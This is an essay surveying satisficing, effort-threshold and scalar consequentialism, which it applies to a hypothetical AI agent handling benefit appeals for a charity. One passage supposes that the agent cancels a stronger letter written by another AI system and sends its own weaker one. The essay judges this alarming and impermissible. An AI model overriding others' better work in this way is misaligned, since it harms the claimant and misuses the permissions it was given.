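Applying the level to each individual stops the agent from sacrificing one person to keep the total high enough, but it still lets her harm people who are well off. If everyone is at 90 and the level is 50, she may push them all down to 50. The individual version is also very demanding, because when she cannot bring everyone up to the level, she falls back on the clause that permits only the best act.

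Rogers thinks that Bradley misread Hurka here. He takes Hurka to mean that an agent may decline to improve a situation that was good enough before she acted, provided she does not make it worse. This version rules out pushing people down from 90 to 50, but Rogers himself found a counterexample to it. Smith eats a cookie and enjoys it. If he had left it alone, he would have had just as much pleasure, and other people would have had more. Smith meets the standard because the situation was good enough beforehand and is no worse now, even though he needlessly deprived other people of some pleasure.

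### Achilles and the poverty line

Only a little pleasure is at stake in Smith's case. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, describes a case with much more at stake, which he calls the Magic Game. Achilles is alone in a room with a keypad and a screen showing the number of people worldwide who live below the poverty line. If he types in a number, that many people will rise above the line and the door will open. He loses nothing by choosing a larger number, since every number takes the same negligible time and effort. Achilles types a fairly large number, well below the one on the screen, and leaves. When asked why he did not help the others, he explains that he is a satisficing consequentialist and that helping this many people in one day is good enough.

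Mulgan thinks this answer is absurd but that Slote has to accept it. He compares Achilles with Slote's dying warrior, who wished for his family to be comfortably well off. Slote discussed only whether the warrior could have asked for more on his family's behalf. Mulgan points out that the warrior could also have asked for something on behalf of everybody else, including people in misery whom he did nothing to help.

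Slote's principle is that we may do less than our best for others once we have done enough good for them. Mulgan asks whether that means enough for each person or enough in total. If it means enough for each person, Achilles acts wrongly, because he has done nothing for the people he left in poverty. But then none of us may stop helping either, since there will always be someone badly off whom we could help. In practice, this reading is as demanding as maximizing. If it means enough in total, we may stop helping at some point, but Achilles was also permitted to leave those people in poverty.

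Suppose "good enough" means lifting a total of ten people out of poverty, which a well-paid donor might manage without ruining herself. Achilles may then type 10 and stop. Requiring a fraction of the best possible outcome would take account of his extraordinary power, but the fraction has to be the same for everyone. At 90 percent, Achilles may leave one in ten poor people in poverty, and the donor has to do nine-tenths of all the good she could. At 10 percent, her duty is much easier to bear, but Achilles may leave nine in ten in poverty.

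Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, argues that any such standard faces a dilemma: if it rarely permits less than the best, it does little to answer the demandingness objection, which was the reason for adopting it, but if it often permits less, it also permits plainly appalling acts. Weber traces the difficulty to a mismatch between how much good an act does and how hard it is to do. Achilles can do an enormous amount of good with one finger, while someone else might have to give up her savings to do a little. A threshold based only on the amount of good done doesn't properly account for this difference in difficulty.

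The advice agent can be in Achilles' position on a quiet day. Suppose a hundred people are waiting, nobody else needs the computation, and any unused tokens expire at midnight. The agent stops after helping forty people, with 1.2 million tokens left. It has done a lot of good by most people's standards, but the charity would hardly accept that forty was enough.

Mulgan thinks satisficing appeals to us because we confuse doing enough good with making enough effort. He imagines two doctors in an overstretched emergency ward. Steady tires easily, and after an hour she is so exhausted that she rests, leaving many patients untreated. Speedy works for two hours and treats twice as many patients as Steady. She then rests even though she still feels fresh and a few patients need urgent treatment. We excuse Steady and blame Speedy. Yet Speedy has done more good, both in total and as a share of what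 she could have done, and the ward is in a better state when she stops. So no threshold for outcomes or contributions can excuse Steady's rest without also excusing Speedy's.

### Two sandbags and a bystander

In a later article, *How Satisficers Get Away with Murder* (2001), Mulgan argued that satisficing permits worse things than neglect. A trolley with ten people aboard is heading for a cliff. Mary is on a bridge above the track with a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and an innocent bystander called Bob. Turri, in *You Can’t Get Away With Murder That Easily*, lists four options for her, none of which requires any sacrifice from her. The last two columns below show the number of lives saved compared with doing nothing, minus Bob's if he dies.

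| Act | What happens | Net lives saved | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the heavy sandbag | The trolley stops | 10 | 100% |
| Shoot Bob | His body stops the trolley | 9 | 90% |
| Throw the light sandbag | The trolley teeters, and two passengers fall to their deaths | 8 | 80% |
| Throw Bob | The trolley kills him and teeters, and one passenger falls to her death | 8 | 80% |

Everyone in this debate agrees that Mary must throw the heavy sandbag. A satisficer who thinks that eight lives out of ten are enough will also permit the light one. But Vallentyne's definition of consequentialism includes a principle he calls "Value promotion", which says that if an act is permissible, so is any better act in the same situation. The satisficer must therefore permit Mary to shoot Bob, which has a better outcome than throwing the light sandbag, and also to throw him off the bridge.

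Maximizers have also long faced the objection that their view permits murder. In a familiar example, a surgeon can secretly kill one person and use the organs to save five patients. Slater observes that the maximizer can at least reply that the killing has the best consequences, and that it horrifies us because murders usually have terrible ones. In Mary's case, the satisficer can't give this reply, because he permits shooting Bob even though throwing a bag of sand would be better by his own measure.

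Turri replies that the light sandbag was never good enough. His standard takes account of what the agent would have to sacrifice, and since Mary sacrifices nothing, only the heavy sandbag is good enough. Vallentyne instead thinks that morality requires us only to promote value sufficiently, but also limits how we may do so, for example by forbidding us to kill innocent people. Mary then may not shoot Bob or throw him. But this view is no longer purely consequentialist, and unless the threshold is strict enough, it still allows her to deliberately throw the light sandbag, which would leave two passengers to die.

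A consequentialist could try to account for the constraint within the theory by counting a murder as worse than an accidental death. Suppose a murder counts as k deaths and the trolley carries N people. Shooting Bob then achieves N − k out of a possible N, which meets a fractional standard p whenever N ≥ k/(1 − p). With p at 0.9 and k at 1, Mulgan's ten passengers are just enough. If a murder counts as ten deaths, Mary may shoot Bob when the trolley carries at least a hundred people. For any value of k, the murder is permissible if there are enough people on the trolley.

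A fixed margin is different because it doesn't depend on the number of passengers. If the margin is smaller than the value of one life, Mary may not shoot Bob, however many passengers are on the trolley. But under the same margin, everyone must save a life whenever they can do so by giving up something less valuable, which brings back the demands of Singer's pond.

### Stepping in and leaving alone

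A defender of Slote may object that his opponents' cases differ from Slote's in a way that matters. Slote's hotel manager and warrior do some good and decline to do more, whereas the man on the couch steps in to spoil something and Mary shoots a bystander. Most of us think doing harm is worse than allowing it, so perhaps we are reacting to the harmful intervention. If so, our reaction is not evidence about people who simply stop at good enough.

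This explains part of our reaction to Mary and the gun, but not our reaction to the light sandbag. She harms nobody by throwing it and leaves the passengers better off than if she had done nothing. Achilles does no harm either, yet what he does still seems plainly wrong. He lifts a great many people out of poverty and merely fails to lift the rest, just as the manager fails to offer the better cabin.

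Preventing an outcome also differs from merely failing to choose it. Rogers gives the example of someone who can see either of two films and picks the one she will enjoy less. The better evening was not already going to happen, so it sounds odd to say that she prevented it, rather than that she precluded it by doing something else. When Smith eats the cookie, however, he stops pleasure that other people were otherwise going to have. Rogers doubts that this difference matters much.

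It is hard to see how a satisficing consequentialist could distinguish preventing a better outcome from failing to bring one about. Suppose that staying on the couch would produce 20 and getting up would produce 100, with no effort or loss to the man either way. His options have the same values as in Bradley's case, but a different act leads to each value. If rightness depends only on values, he may stay put in the new case only if he may get up and block the better outcome in the old one. A theory that treats the two cases differently has to give weight to how an outcome comes about as well as to how good it is.

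Bradley considers whether a satisficer could make room for the difference with a principle he calls "Only Doings Count". Read literally, it means judging an agent by what he brings about and ignoring what he merely allows. The man on the couch would then get no credit for the outcome worth 100, which comes about if he just sits there, but he would get credit for the 20 he produces by getting up. Blocking the better outcome would therefore look like the better choice. The principle would also excuse someone who watches a child drown in a shallow pond, since she only allows the death, so a satisficer who used it to permit small omissions would have to permit enormous ones as well.

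### Cancelling a better letter

The advice agent can prevent a better outcome or preclude one, and the difference matters in practice even if it isn't part of the theory. Suppose the agent has written two appeal letters and sends the weaker one, which gives the woman a 60 percent chance of success instead of 65. Like choosing the duller film, this precludes a better outcome rather than preventing it, because neither letter was going to the tribunal until the agent picked one.

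Now suppose that a second AI system, run by a legal clinic, has written the stronger letter. The letter is due to go out at five o'clock, and the advice agent has to approve or cancel it, which takes the same few tokens either way. The agent reads the letter, correctly judges that it is better than its own, cancels it and has its own sent instead. As before, her chance of winning falls from 65 percent to 60, and nothing else is at stake.

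| Standard | Lowest chance that passes | May the agent send the weaker letter? | May it cancel the stronger one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | 65% | No | No |
| At least a 50% chance | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| At least 0.9 of the best chance | 58.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Within 10 points of the best chance | 55% | Yes | Yes |

The answers in the last two columns match in every row, as they must if only the outcome counts. But while a charity would be disappointed by an agent that sent the weaker of its own letters, it would find the cancellation much more alarming, because an agent that removes better work by others could do damage wherever it has permission to act.

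A satisficer can point out that cancelling usually does further harm. The clinic might stop sharing its work, for example, and other claimants would then lose good letters. If that harm is equivalent to another five points off the woman's chances, the cancellation is worth 55, and the fractional standard forbids it because it falls below the required 58.5. But this result depends on the size of the harm, and if it were equivalent to only one point, the standard would allow the agent to cancel.

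The agent can't use scarce compute as an excuse for cancelling the letter, because cancelling it saves none. If the clinic's system were still working on the letter and drawing on the same budget, and the man with the hospital letter needed those tokens more, the agent would have a good reason to stop the work, and preventing the better outcome would no longer be gratuitous.

### Bradley's two conditions

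Bradley did not claim to have ruled out every possible form of satisficing. He set two conditions that a version must meet to be worth considering:

1. It must solve some problem that maximizing consequentialism faces.
2. It must not permit the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

Either condition is easy to meet without the other. A very low threshold can meet the first by making morality undemanding, and maximizing meets the second. The problems the first condition refers to include the demandingness objection and the lack of room for supererogation.

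It is less clear which problem a threshold would solve for an AI agent, since the demandingness objection has no force if the system has nothing to lose. A threshold might still leave room for an agent to do more than duty requires, but that is a weak reason to let it do less for the woman when doing more requires no sacrifice. The agent's limited compute is a more promising reason, unless a maximizer that accounts for the compute it uses already handles that limit.

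Rogers makes the second condition stricter. Bradley had found one version that never permits gratuitous prevention, because it lets an agent choose a worse outcome only when the better one would require some sacrifice from her. Bradley rejected it anyway, since it excuses her even when the sacrifice is too small to justify the loss to others. Rogers calls this inappropriate prevention, meaning that the agent has a reason for what she does but not a good enough one. He requires a satisfactory theory to forbid both kinds of prevention.

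## Thresholds set by the agent's sacrifice or effort

The man on the couch has no excuse for getting up, since he would lose nothing by staying there. People often have a better excuse for doing less good than they could, because doing more would take their money, sleep or health. A satisficer can account for this by letting an agent fall short of the best only when the best would require her to sacrifice something.

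Mulgan objected that a theory of this kind is no longer consequentialist, because it defines duties partly by what the agent gives up. Rogers replied, correctly, that the agent's loss is itself a consequence of her act. But most consequentialists give her loss the same weight as a stranger's, while under these theories, her loss can excuse her when an equal loss to a stranger would not. So these theories avoid the general argument against satisficing, which depends on the assumption that options with the same values always have the same moral status.

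### Nothing important to lose

Turri holds that Mary should throw the heavy sandbag because she would lose nothing by it. This verdict rests on the condition that an outcome is good enough only if it is at least as good as any the agent could achieve without giving up something of appreciable personal importance. Turri sees "no interesting sense" in which it is too demanding to ask for a better outcome when the agent can produce it without sacrificing anything.

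He also imagines a Mary with a damaged spine, whom the effort of throwing the heavy bag would paralyse. The condition no longer tells her to throw it, but it doesn't permit the light bag either, because it states only what an outcome needs in order to be good enough, and not what would suffice. The quickest way to complete the theory is to say that any outcome that meets the condition is good enough. Turri himself calls this version extremely dubious, and it's easy to see one reason. Suppose a doctor could spend her holiday taking medicines to a flooded town:

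| Act | Value of the outcome | What the doctor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fly out with the medicines | 1,000 | Her holiday |
| Stay at home | 50 | Nothing |
| Fly out and leave the medicines behind | 50 | Her holiday |

The best she can do without a sacrifice is worth 50, so every act in the table passes. She is therefore allowed to give up her holiday and, for no reason, achieve only a twentieth of what the same sacrifice could have achieved.

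Bradley's *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) also considers theories with a clause about personal sacrifice and concludes that they all fail. Under the most promising one, based on a suggestion by Garrett Cullity, an act is right if it produces the most value, or if it reaches a fixed level of value and every better alternative would be worse for the agent. The doctor may no longer leave the medicines behind, since taking them would be better and no worse for her.

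The problem is that any loss is enough, however small. Suppose the fixed level is 50 and a van is bringing medicine to a man called Will. Jack can let the van pass, or he can stop the driver to buy an ice cream, which will make the medicine arrive too late.

| Act | Jack's well-being | Will's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the van pass | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Stop the van | 11 | 39 | 50 |

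Jack does one unit better by stopping the van, so the theory excuses him. This is what Rogers calls inappropriate prevention.

Rogers therefore compares the agent's sacrifice with the good at stake. In his final theory, which *Accommodating Options* quotes in full, an act is right if it produces the most value, or if it meets three conditions:

1. The situation after the act is worth at least a fixed amount, n.
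2. It is worth no less than the situation before the act.
3. Every better alternative would either leave the agent significantly worse off, relative to what is at stake, or fail to make the situation appreciably better.

Jack fails the third condition because one unit is very small compared with Will's loss. The last part of that condition covers Trent, who is relaxing on a bench and would enjoy a candy bar from a nearby stand slightly more. Fetching it would leave him better off, so it would not be a sacrifice. Rogers still permits him to stay on the bench because the walk takes considerable effort for so little extra pleasure. Rogers therefore distinguishes a sacrifice, which lowers the agent's welfare, from a cost, which is the energy or work an act takes.

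*Accommodating Options* objects that the theory still interferes in people's private affairs. If I would enjoy a holiday in Fiji appreciably more than one in Belgium, and lose nothing by choosing Fiji, I act wrongly by going to Belgium. It also objects that nothing in the theory tells us how to set n. When no available act reaches n, only the clause about producing the most value applies. I would then have to die to save a stranger who would get one more unit of well-being out of life than I would.

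This last objection suggests that Rogers's view would be better without n. The comparison between sacrifice and benefit already excuses people, and the only effect of n is to remove that excuse when things are going badly, which is when helpers face the heaviest demands.

### Willpower in place of welfare

Chappell drops n. He thinks satisficers are wrong to look for a good-enough outcome at all. He would instead limit the burden that morality can impose and ask people to do as much good as they can within that limit. On his view, someone who chooses to take on a heavier burden must still do as much good as possible with it.

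He measures burdens by willpower, the mental effort of getting oneself to act. Let E(a) be the willpower that act a takes, and let X be the effort ceiling, the most willpower that morality can require in the situation. Then a is right if and only if V(a) ≥ V(b) for every act b with E(b) ≤ max(X, E(a)).

Suppose a tired volunteer at the charity has a ceiling of 10 and these options at the end of her shift:

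| Act | Willpower | Good done | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go home now | 0 | 0 | No |
| Finish one appeal | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| Stay late and tidy a second appeal | 15 | 45 | No |
| Stay late and finish the second appeal | 15 | 80 | Yes |

She has to finish one appeal. If she stays late, she has to finish the second, because tidying it would take just as much willpower and do less good. *Satisficing by Effort* (2011), an early version of the theory that Chappell posted on his blog, lacked the clause about E(a). It would have let her stay late just to tidy, since that would achieve 45, more than the 40 she could achieve within the ceiling.

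The man on the couch is not permitted to get up, because he could do more good with no more willpower by staying put. Nor does he go beyond duty by lying there while the good outcome comes about, since for Chappell only an act that takes more than X can do that. Satisficers who define supererogation as doing more than enough good have trouble denying that he goes beyond duty.

Chappell uses two cases to defend setting the threshold by willpower rather than welfare. In one, you could donate part of your savings to effective charities, which you have never seriously considered. In the other, you set up the same donation while sleepwalking, got used to the idea in a dream, and now need only refrain from cancelling it. You would lose the same money in both cases, but the first takes much more willpower. An act can also take a lot of willpower without making you worse off. Regular exercise, for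 example, may benefit a lazy person even in the moment and still be very hard to begin.

Chappell takes another objection to a limit on welfare costs from the philosopher David Sobel. If it is too demanding to make the rich give up money, it should also be too demanding to leave the poor without it, since they lose far more. Chappell can answer that only the rich are being told to do something difficult.

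The ceiling itself comes from norms of blame. We blame people who show too little concern for others, and X is the amount of willpower a particular person must be ready to use, at a particular time, to show enough. A selfish man has to struggle against his selfishness, so his ceiling is high. If he later becomes kinder, he might need only a quarter of the willpower to treat people decently, and his ceiling falls to a quarter of what it was. This gives Chappell an explanation of where the threshold lies, which Rogers did not have. (He keeps a maximizing account of what we have most reason to do, and offers the ceiling as an account of what we may do without blame.)

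Chappell worries most about the objection that the theory seems to forbid hobbies such as training for a marathon, which takes willpower that could have gone into helping people. He suggests that putting effort only into good causes for a lifetime would be far harder than it looks when we consider a single act. He admits that this reply is only a sketch, and accepts that anyone who could easily direct every effort to good causes ought to do so.

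### A little more effort for much more good

Slater first objected that Chappell's theory is too harsh. Suppose you needn't take your mother out at all but decide to, and choose your favourite restaurant over hers. If both trips take the same effort and hers would produce slightly more happiness in total, Chappell's rule makes your choice wrong. Slater conceded that a defender might call this a minor wrong and accept the result.

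His later, more serious objection gives a method for constructing cases with three options. In the first, the agent does nothing, which is permissible because helping would be too much to ask. In the second, she uses five points of effort and produces ten units of good. In the third, she uses slightly more effort and produces ten thousand units. Chappell's rule permits the second option because no act that takes five points of effort or less does more good.

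One of Slater's cases, adapted from the philosopher Joe Horton, fits this pattern. Horton imagined two children about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but either way your arms will be crushed. It seems permissible to do nothing, but wrong to sacrifice your arms for one child when you could have saved two. Chappell's rule gets this right, since both rescues take the same effort. Slater then adds that the second child has a cold, which you would catch, and that knowing this makes saving both very slightly harder. With that change, the rule permits you to save only one child.

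Raising the ceiling doesn't help, because the case depends on there being no duty to lose one's arms. Slater instead tries comparing efforts less exactly, so that an agent who goes beyond the ceiling must do the most good possible at roughly her level of effort. But suppose a donor finds any gift from £50 to £99 about equally hard to make, and £100 noticeably harder. If £50 saves one child and £100 saves two, under the new rule she must give £99, which saves one child and buys some toys. We could reapply the rule at £99 and at each new amount, but then a series of small steps could require her to give all her money.

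Another repair would forbid the agent from choosing an option only when another would do *significantly* more good for similar effort. If "significantly" means a large share of the total, murder becomes permissible again once the trolley carries enough passengers. If it means a fixed amount, such as one life, then a donor who has just given part of her salary must give a few dollars more whenever that would save another life. Her obligation could continue with no obvious end, even though her neighbour who did only the minimum need not do anything more.

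The most promising repair divides the extra good by the extra effort and requires the better act when the ratio is high enough. Slater thinks it fails for people with unusual motives. He imagines a woman who can stop a trolley by throwing a sandbag or by shooting Bob, but who would lose her legs reaching either the sandbag or the gun, so she is permitted to do nothing. She also hates Bob so much that she would find it agonizing to walk past the gun. Throwing the sandbag would therefore take so much more effort than shooting Bob that the extra good doesn't justify it, and the theory permits her to shoot him.

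Chappell answers ordinary malice by raising the ceiling with an agent's ill will, but it's not obvious that this helps here. Suppose most people have a ceiling of 50 and need 60 points of willpower to take either path, so they are permitted to stay where they are. For the woman who hates Bob, throwing the sandbag takes 90. If we raise her ceiling by 30 to make up for the hatred, it reaches 80, and shooting Bob is the best thing she can do within it. She would have to shoot him unless she were willing to make the greater effort of throwing the sandbag. If we raise the ceiling to 90, she must lose her legs for strangers, though kinder people needn't.

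We could also measure effort by what a typical person would find difficult. Slater replies that this abandons the reason for looking at effort, which was to avoid requiring too much of the actual person who has to act.

### Weber's ratio

Weber thinks the ceiling is the mistake. He gives one example in which morality requires less than the best although the burden is small, and another in which it requires an enormous sacrifice.

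In the first case, a billing error has left me with a spare bouquet. My elderly neighbour would enjoy it a little, but the weather is bad and my chair is comfortable. The burden of going next door is well below any sensible ceiling, so Chappell has to say that I act wrongly by staying in, which Weber finds excessive. In the second case, I am stuck on a railway line in front of a packed express train and can save myself only by blowing up the train. It seems I must let myself die, even though that is about as burdensome as anything could be.

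Weber therefore compares burdens with benefits directly. His burden-utility ratio for a more burdensome act b, compared with an act a, is

(V(b) − V(a)) / (B(b) − B(a)),

where B is the burden on the agent, which may be lost welfare or effort of will. An act is right if and only if it passes two tests. No alternative with an equal or smaller burden may have a better outcome, and no better alternative with a larger burden may have a ratio that reaches a certain threshold. Weber does not say what the threshold is. Suppose it is 20, that a life is worth 1,000 units of good, and that dying is a burden of 1,000 and losing both arms a burden of 300. The extra good in the table already takes the agent's own loss into account.

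| More burdensome act, and the alternative | Extra good | Extra burden | Ratio | Required instead of the alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the flowers, not stay in | 5 | 1 | 5 | No |
| Die, not blow up a train with 200 people on it | 199,000 | 1,000 | 199 | Yes |
| Save two children and lose both arms, not do nothing | 1,700 | 300 | 5.7 | No |
| Save both children and catch a cold, not save one | 999 | 1 | 999 | Yes |

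The last two rows give the answers Slater wanted. You need not give up your arms, but if you do, you have to save both children.

If t is the threshold, a ratio of at least t means that V(b) − tB(b) ≥ V(a) − tB(a). So the least burdensome act that Weber permits is the one that maximizes V − tB, or the most burdensome of these if several tie. A maximizer who gave her own burdens extra weight would choose the same act. Weber also permits an agent to do more than this, provided she does it efficiently. He acknowledges that his theory has the same structure as a proposal by Samuel Scheffler, who let agents give their own interests proportionately more weight than other people's. Neither theory makes an outcome good enough because of how good it is.

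Repeated demands are a problem for any fixed ratio of benefit to burden. If I must give €50 to save a life, and another €50 will always save another life, I seem to have to go on until I have nothing left. Ulla Wessels proposed a "bulk discount", under which agents who have already taken on a lot may ask for a larger benefit before they have to do more. Weber shows how to add this to his formula by making burdens count exponentially, but thinks it unnecessary because each €50 hurts more as I become poorer, which already lowers the ratio. When the burden is effort, he sees no reason to treat the twenty-first hour of hard work differently from the first if it takes no more willpower.

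The woman who hates Bob is a harder case for Weber. Throwing the sandbag would save one more life than shooting him, and that life is worth 1,000. If walking past the gun is a burden of 60 for her, the extra good is 940 and the ratio is below 16, so at a threshold of 20 she may shoot him. Weber notes that Slater's version of the ratio kept a ceiling, but removing the ceiling doesn't change this result. A higher threshold would permit shooting in even more cases, and a lower one would bring back more of the demands that the theory was supposed to reduce.

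One of Weber's own examples causes more trouble for his theory. A stranger has a drug that he and I both need to survive. Everyday morality forbids me to kill him for it, and Weber cites this as evidence that there is no upper limit to the burdens morality can impose. But one of us will die in any case, so if only well-being counts, sparing him produces no extra good, and the burden on me is death. The ratio of good to burden is therefore zero, and Weber's theory lets me kill him, whatever the threshold. Weber could count murder as worse than other deaths, but at a threshold of 20 he would have to count it as at least 21 deaths. Critics have raised this problem for Scheffler too. *Accommodating Options* mentions Shelly Kagan's complaint that arguments for letting people favour themselves may also let them harm others.

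Even so, Weber's ratio handles the ordinary cases better than a fixed level of good or effort. It explains why a small favour can be optional and why a small extra effort can become required when a life depends on it. This assumes that B measures something real for the agent.

### An agent with nothing to lose

It isn't clear that the advice agent bears any burden when it uses another 20,000 tokens on the woman's appeal. Chappell says he means the effort of getting yourself to the gym, not of lifting the weights. Producing tokens looks much more like lifting weights. A long chain of calculation shows that a task took a lot of work, but not that the system had to overcome any reluctance to do it.

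The agent also does not tire. Mulgan's doctor Steady could rest after an hour because she was exhausted, but if the advice agent starts afresh with each person, answering its hundredth appeal of the day is no harder than answering the first.

Suppose, then, that the agent bears no burden at all. The permission to do less than the best now disappears from almost all of these theories:

- Turri's condition asks for the best outcome available without a sacrifice, and every available outcome is now of that kind.
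- Cullity's version excuses a worse act only if the better ones would be worse for the agent, and none would be.
- Chappell's rule compares acts that take no more effort than the one chosen, which is now all of them.
- Weber's ratio is undefined, because the burdens are equal, and his other test tells the agent to choose the best outcome.

Rogers makes a small exception for improvements that aren't appreciable, but five percentage points on an appeal for a disability benefit are surely appreciable, so the agent has to send the stronger of its two letters.

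Chappell accepts this result for a human. He imagines that Adam has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions and attachments, and can save either five strangers or his best friend. In this "coldly robotic state", as Chappell calls it, Adam would find it easy to save the strangers, although he will be devastated when the pill wears off. Chappell says that if saving the five is best, Adam must do it. This may seem unfair to Adam, who will grieve for the rest of his life, but an agent that would not grieve later would have even weaker grounds for complaint.

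Grau (2009), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, reached a similar conclusion about robots from a different objection to utilitarianism. Bernard Williams had argued that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity by requiring them to set aside the projects and attachments that make them who they are. Susan Wolf added that a person wholly devoted to morality would barely have a self. Grau finds these objections powerful for humans but doubts that they carry much weight for robots, since a robot's maker largely decides whether it has projects that could conflict with morality. He does not conclude that robots should be utilitarians, because utilitarianism might still require a robot to sacrifice innocent people for the greater good, and those people would have as strong an objection as if a human had done it.

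So the demandingness objection doesn't permit the agent to stop early for its own sake. The agent still needn't work on one appeal forever, because a maximizer also counts what the man with the hospital letter would lose.

We shouldn't count the man's loss a second time by calling it the agent's burden. Suppose that more work on the appeal would do the woman 12 units of good but deprive the man of 10. Continuing is better by 2 units. If we also enter the man's 10 units as a burden in Weber's formula, the ratio is only 0.2, so at any plausible threshold the agent may stop. The agent would then be favouring the man over the woman merely because we had classified his loss as a burden on the agent. The extra weight was meant to protect someone who has to make a sacrifice, but the man, like the woman, is waiting for help.

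Thinking can be a burden for a person, which complicates the comparison with an AI system. A reader of *Satisficing by Effort* suggested that we may simply guess between two easy acts when one is much better but finding out which would take a huge amount of research. Chappell replied that we should distinguish what is objectively permissible from what is permissible on the agent's evidence, and use expected value for the second. Both guesses then have the same expected value. Researching first has a higher expected value, but it may take more effort than morality can require.

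Only part of that reply applies to the advice agent. The agent may not know whether an hour of research would turn up a useful precedent, but expected value already accounts for that uncertainty. If research isn't strenuous for the agent, though, it can't decline because the research is too much to ask. It needs to show that the tokens would do more good elsewhere, or that the research would probably achieve too little to justify what somebody else pays for it.

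### When the owner pays

Somebody does pay for the computation, and that person may be able to give the burden as a reason for not doing more. Suppose the woman's nephew hires an AI agent to work on her appeal and pays for the tokens out of his own wages. Most of the theories above limit how much he must spend. If he has already done what morality requires of him, he may set a budget of $20 and spend no more.

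The permission to do less belongs to the nephew, however, and the agent doesn't acquire it by spending his money. If you give a friend £100 to take to a charity, your friend can't hand over £50 and return the rest on the ground that you weren't obliged to give so much. Similarly, if the nephew has set aside $20 to get his aunt the best letter it will buy, the agent shouldn't stop at $5 just because he has done enough for her. He may not want to use his permission. He can tell the agent to stop as soon as the letter is adequate, but then it stops because he has decided how much to give.

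The nephew's burden may also be too small to excuse much. Suppose the benefit is worth $6,000 a year, and another 20,000 tokens would cost him 20 cents and raise her chance of winning by five percentage points. Her expected gain would be $300 in the first year alone. Unless he is desperately poor, Weber's ratio would require him to pay. If further improvements were always as cheap and as useful, he would be like the donor who can always save another life for €50. But her chance of winning can't keep rising by five points, so the ratio falls as the benefits shrink, usually long before he feels poorer.

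A charity has an even weaker claim to be making a sacrifice, because its money is there to help people. If spending $100 on a human adviser instead of tokens is an excellent decision, that is because the adviser helps more claimants. Staff who give up part of their pay to keep the agent running do bear a burden, and they may decide how much to give up.

These excuses cover an act only if it spares someone sacrifice or effort. The two finished appeal letters take the same effort to send, and neither the nephew nor the charity would be better off if the agent sent the weaker one, so the excuses don't cover sending it.

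### If the AI has interests of its own

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent has no welfare to lose. If an AI system could suffer, or had projects that mattered to it, it might be able to make a sacrifice, and Turri's condition would no longer settle the matter so quickly. The system's welfare would also count toward the value of the outcome, so even an ordinary maximizer would have to consider it.

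But we would still need to know what the system's interests were. Running for longer might be unpleasant for it, or pleasant, or make no difference, and we can't learn which from a token count. On Chappell's view, we would also have to ask whether the system found it hard to make itself continue. It might have a strong trained tendency to finish quickly, but that would amount to difficulty in his sense only if the system had something like a will that had to overcome the tendency. The charity could perhaps remove the tendency by changing the system's instructions.

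Grau thinks that a robot's makers should consider, before they build it, whether it will have the kind of self that needs a meaningful life, with commitments that morality might ask it to give up. This worries him more than whether the robot is conscious or rational. He argues that it may be wrong to make a moral robot with such a self and then burden it with projects that it must always subordinate to helping others. This is a reason not to give the charity's advice agent a desire for time off. It would be strange for the charity to justify a lower standard of help by creating an agent for whom the higher standard is too demanding.

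If the agent did have such a longing, it might be entitled to stop work at six o'clock, and the charity would have to find another way to help whoever was still waiting. Under Chappell's and Weber's rules, it would still have to do the most good it could for a given burden while it was working. If the woman's appeal and the man's letter were equally tiring, it would have to work on whichever would do more good. And if it had written both versions of the appeal before six, it would have to send the better one, since sending the weaker one wouldn't give it any more free time that evening.

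## Scalar consequentialism

Maximizers and satisficers disagree about where to draw the line between right and wrong. Scalar consequentialists think consequentialism has no such line. On their view, an act can be better or worse than the agent's other options, by a little or a lot, and how the options compare is all there is to know about their morality.

The strength of the moral reason to do a rather than b depends only on V(a) − V(b), where V(a) is again the value of the consequences of act a. Suppose the advice agent has also drafted a third appeal letter, which gives the wrong deadline and leaves the woman with a 10 percent chance of winning.

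| Letter sent | Her chance | Maximizing | Satisficing (at least 50%) | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second letter | 65% | Right | Right | Best |
| First letter | 60% | Wrong | Right | Worse by 5 points |
| Letter with the wrong deadline | 10% | Wrong | Wrong | Worse by 55 points |

The maximizer counts the first letter as wrong, just like a blunder, while the satisficer counts it as permissible, along with the best letter. The scalar consequentialist doesn't classify the letters as permissible or wrong.

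However, the table makes the rival views look cruder than they are. McElwee (2022), in *Right and Wrong*, separates four claims that scalar consequentialists make. The first three are that we should rank all the available acts, that we should not merely sort them into permissible and impermissible, and that we should say how much better one is than another. The fourth is that moral theory, at its most basic level, should give up obligation and wrongness altogether. A maximizer can accept the first three and agree that the wrong deadline is far worse than the slightly weaker letter. A satisficer needs a ranking before she can place a threshold on it. Only the fourth claim sets the scalar view apart, so its defenders have to support that claim.

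### From Slote to Norcross

Slote named "scalar morality" in *Common-sense Morality and Consequentialism* (1985), which also discusses satisficing. Frances Howard-Snyder took the idea further in *The Heart of Consequentialism* (1994). Chappell reports in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* that Howard-Snyder held the heart of the theory to be the claim that the better an outcome is, the more moral reason an agent has to produce it. She thought that once a consequentialist has said there is more moral reason to do A than B, it is hard to see what is added by saying that the agent is required to do A.

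Alastair Norcross has since become the view's main defender. *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (Norcross, 2006) argued that utilitarians had copied the idea of duty from their opponents. Someone who believes in a duty to keep promises has an obvious place to draw the line between right and wrong, because an act either keeps the promise or doesn't. Utilitarians care about amounts of good, which have no such natural break. *Morality by Degrees* (Norcross, 2020) extended the argument to book length.

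Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, defends a milder version. He keeps rightness but treats it as a matter of degree, like heat, and would welcome "righter" and "wronger" as English words. He points out that Mill described acts as right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", which suggests a scale. Norcross, by contrast, denies that there is any single property of rightness, even one that comes in degrees.

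### A line anywhere on the scale

The first argument for giving up the line between right and wrong is that anywhere we draw it will be arbitrary. Suppose morality requires people to give 10 percent of their income to the poor. For two people with the same income, going from 9 to 10 percent gives the poor as much extra money as going from 11 to 12. Yet the first increase turns a wrong act into a right one, while the second only improves an act that was already right. Norcross sees no reason for a utilitarian to treat equal increases so differently.

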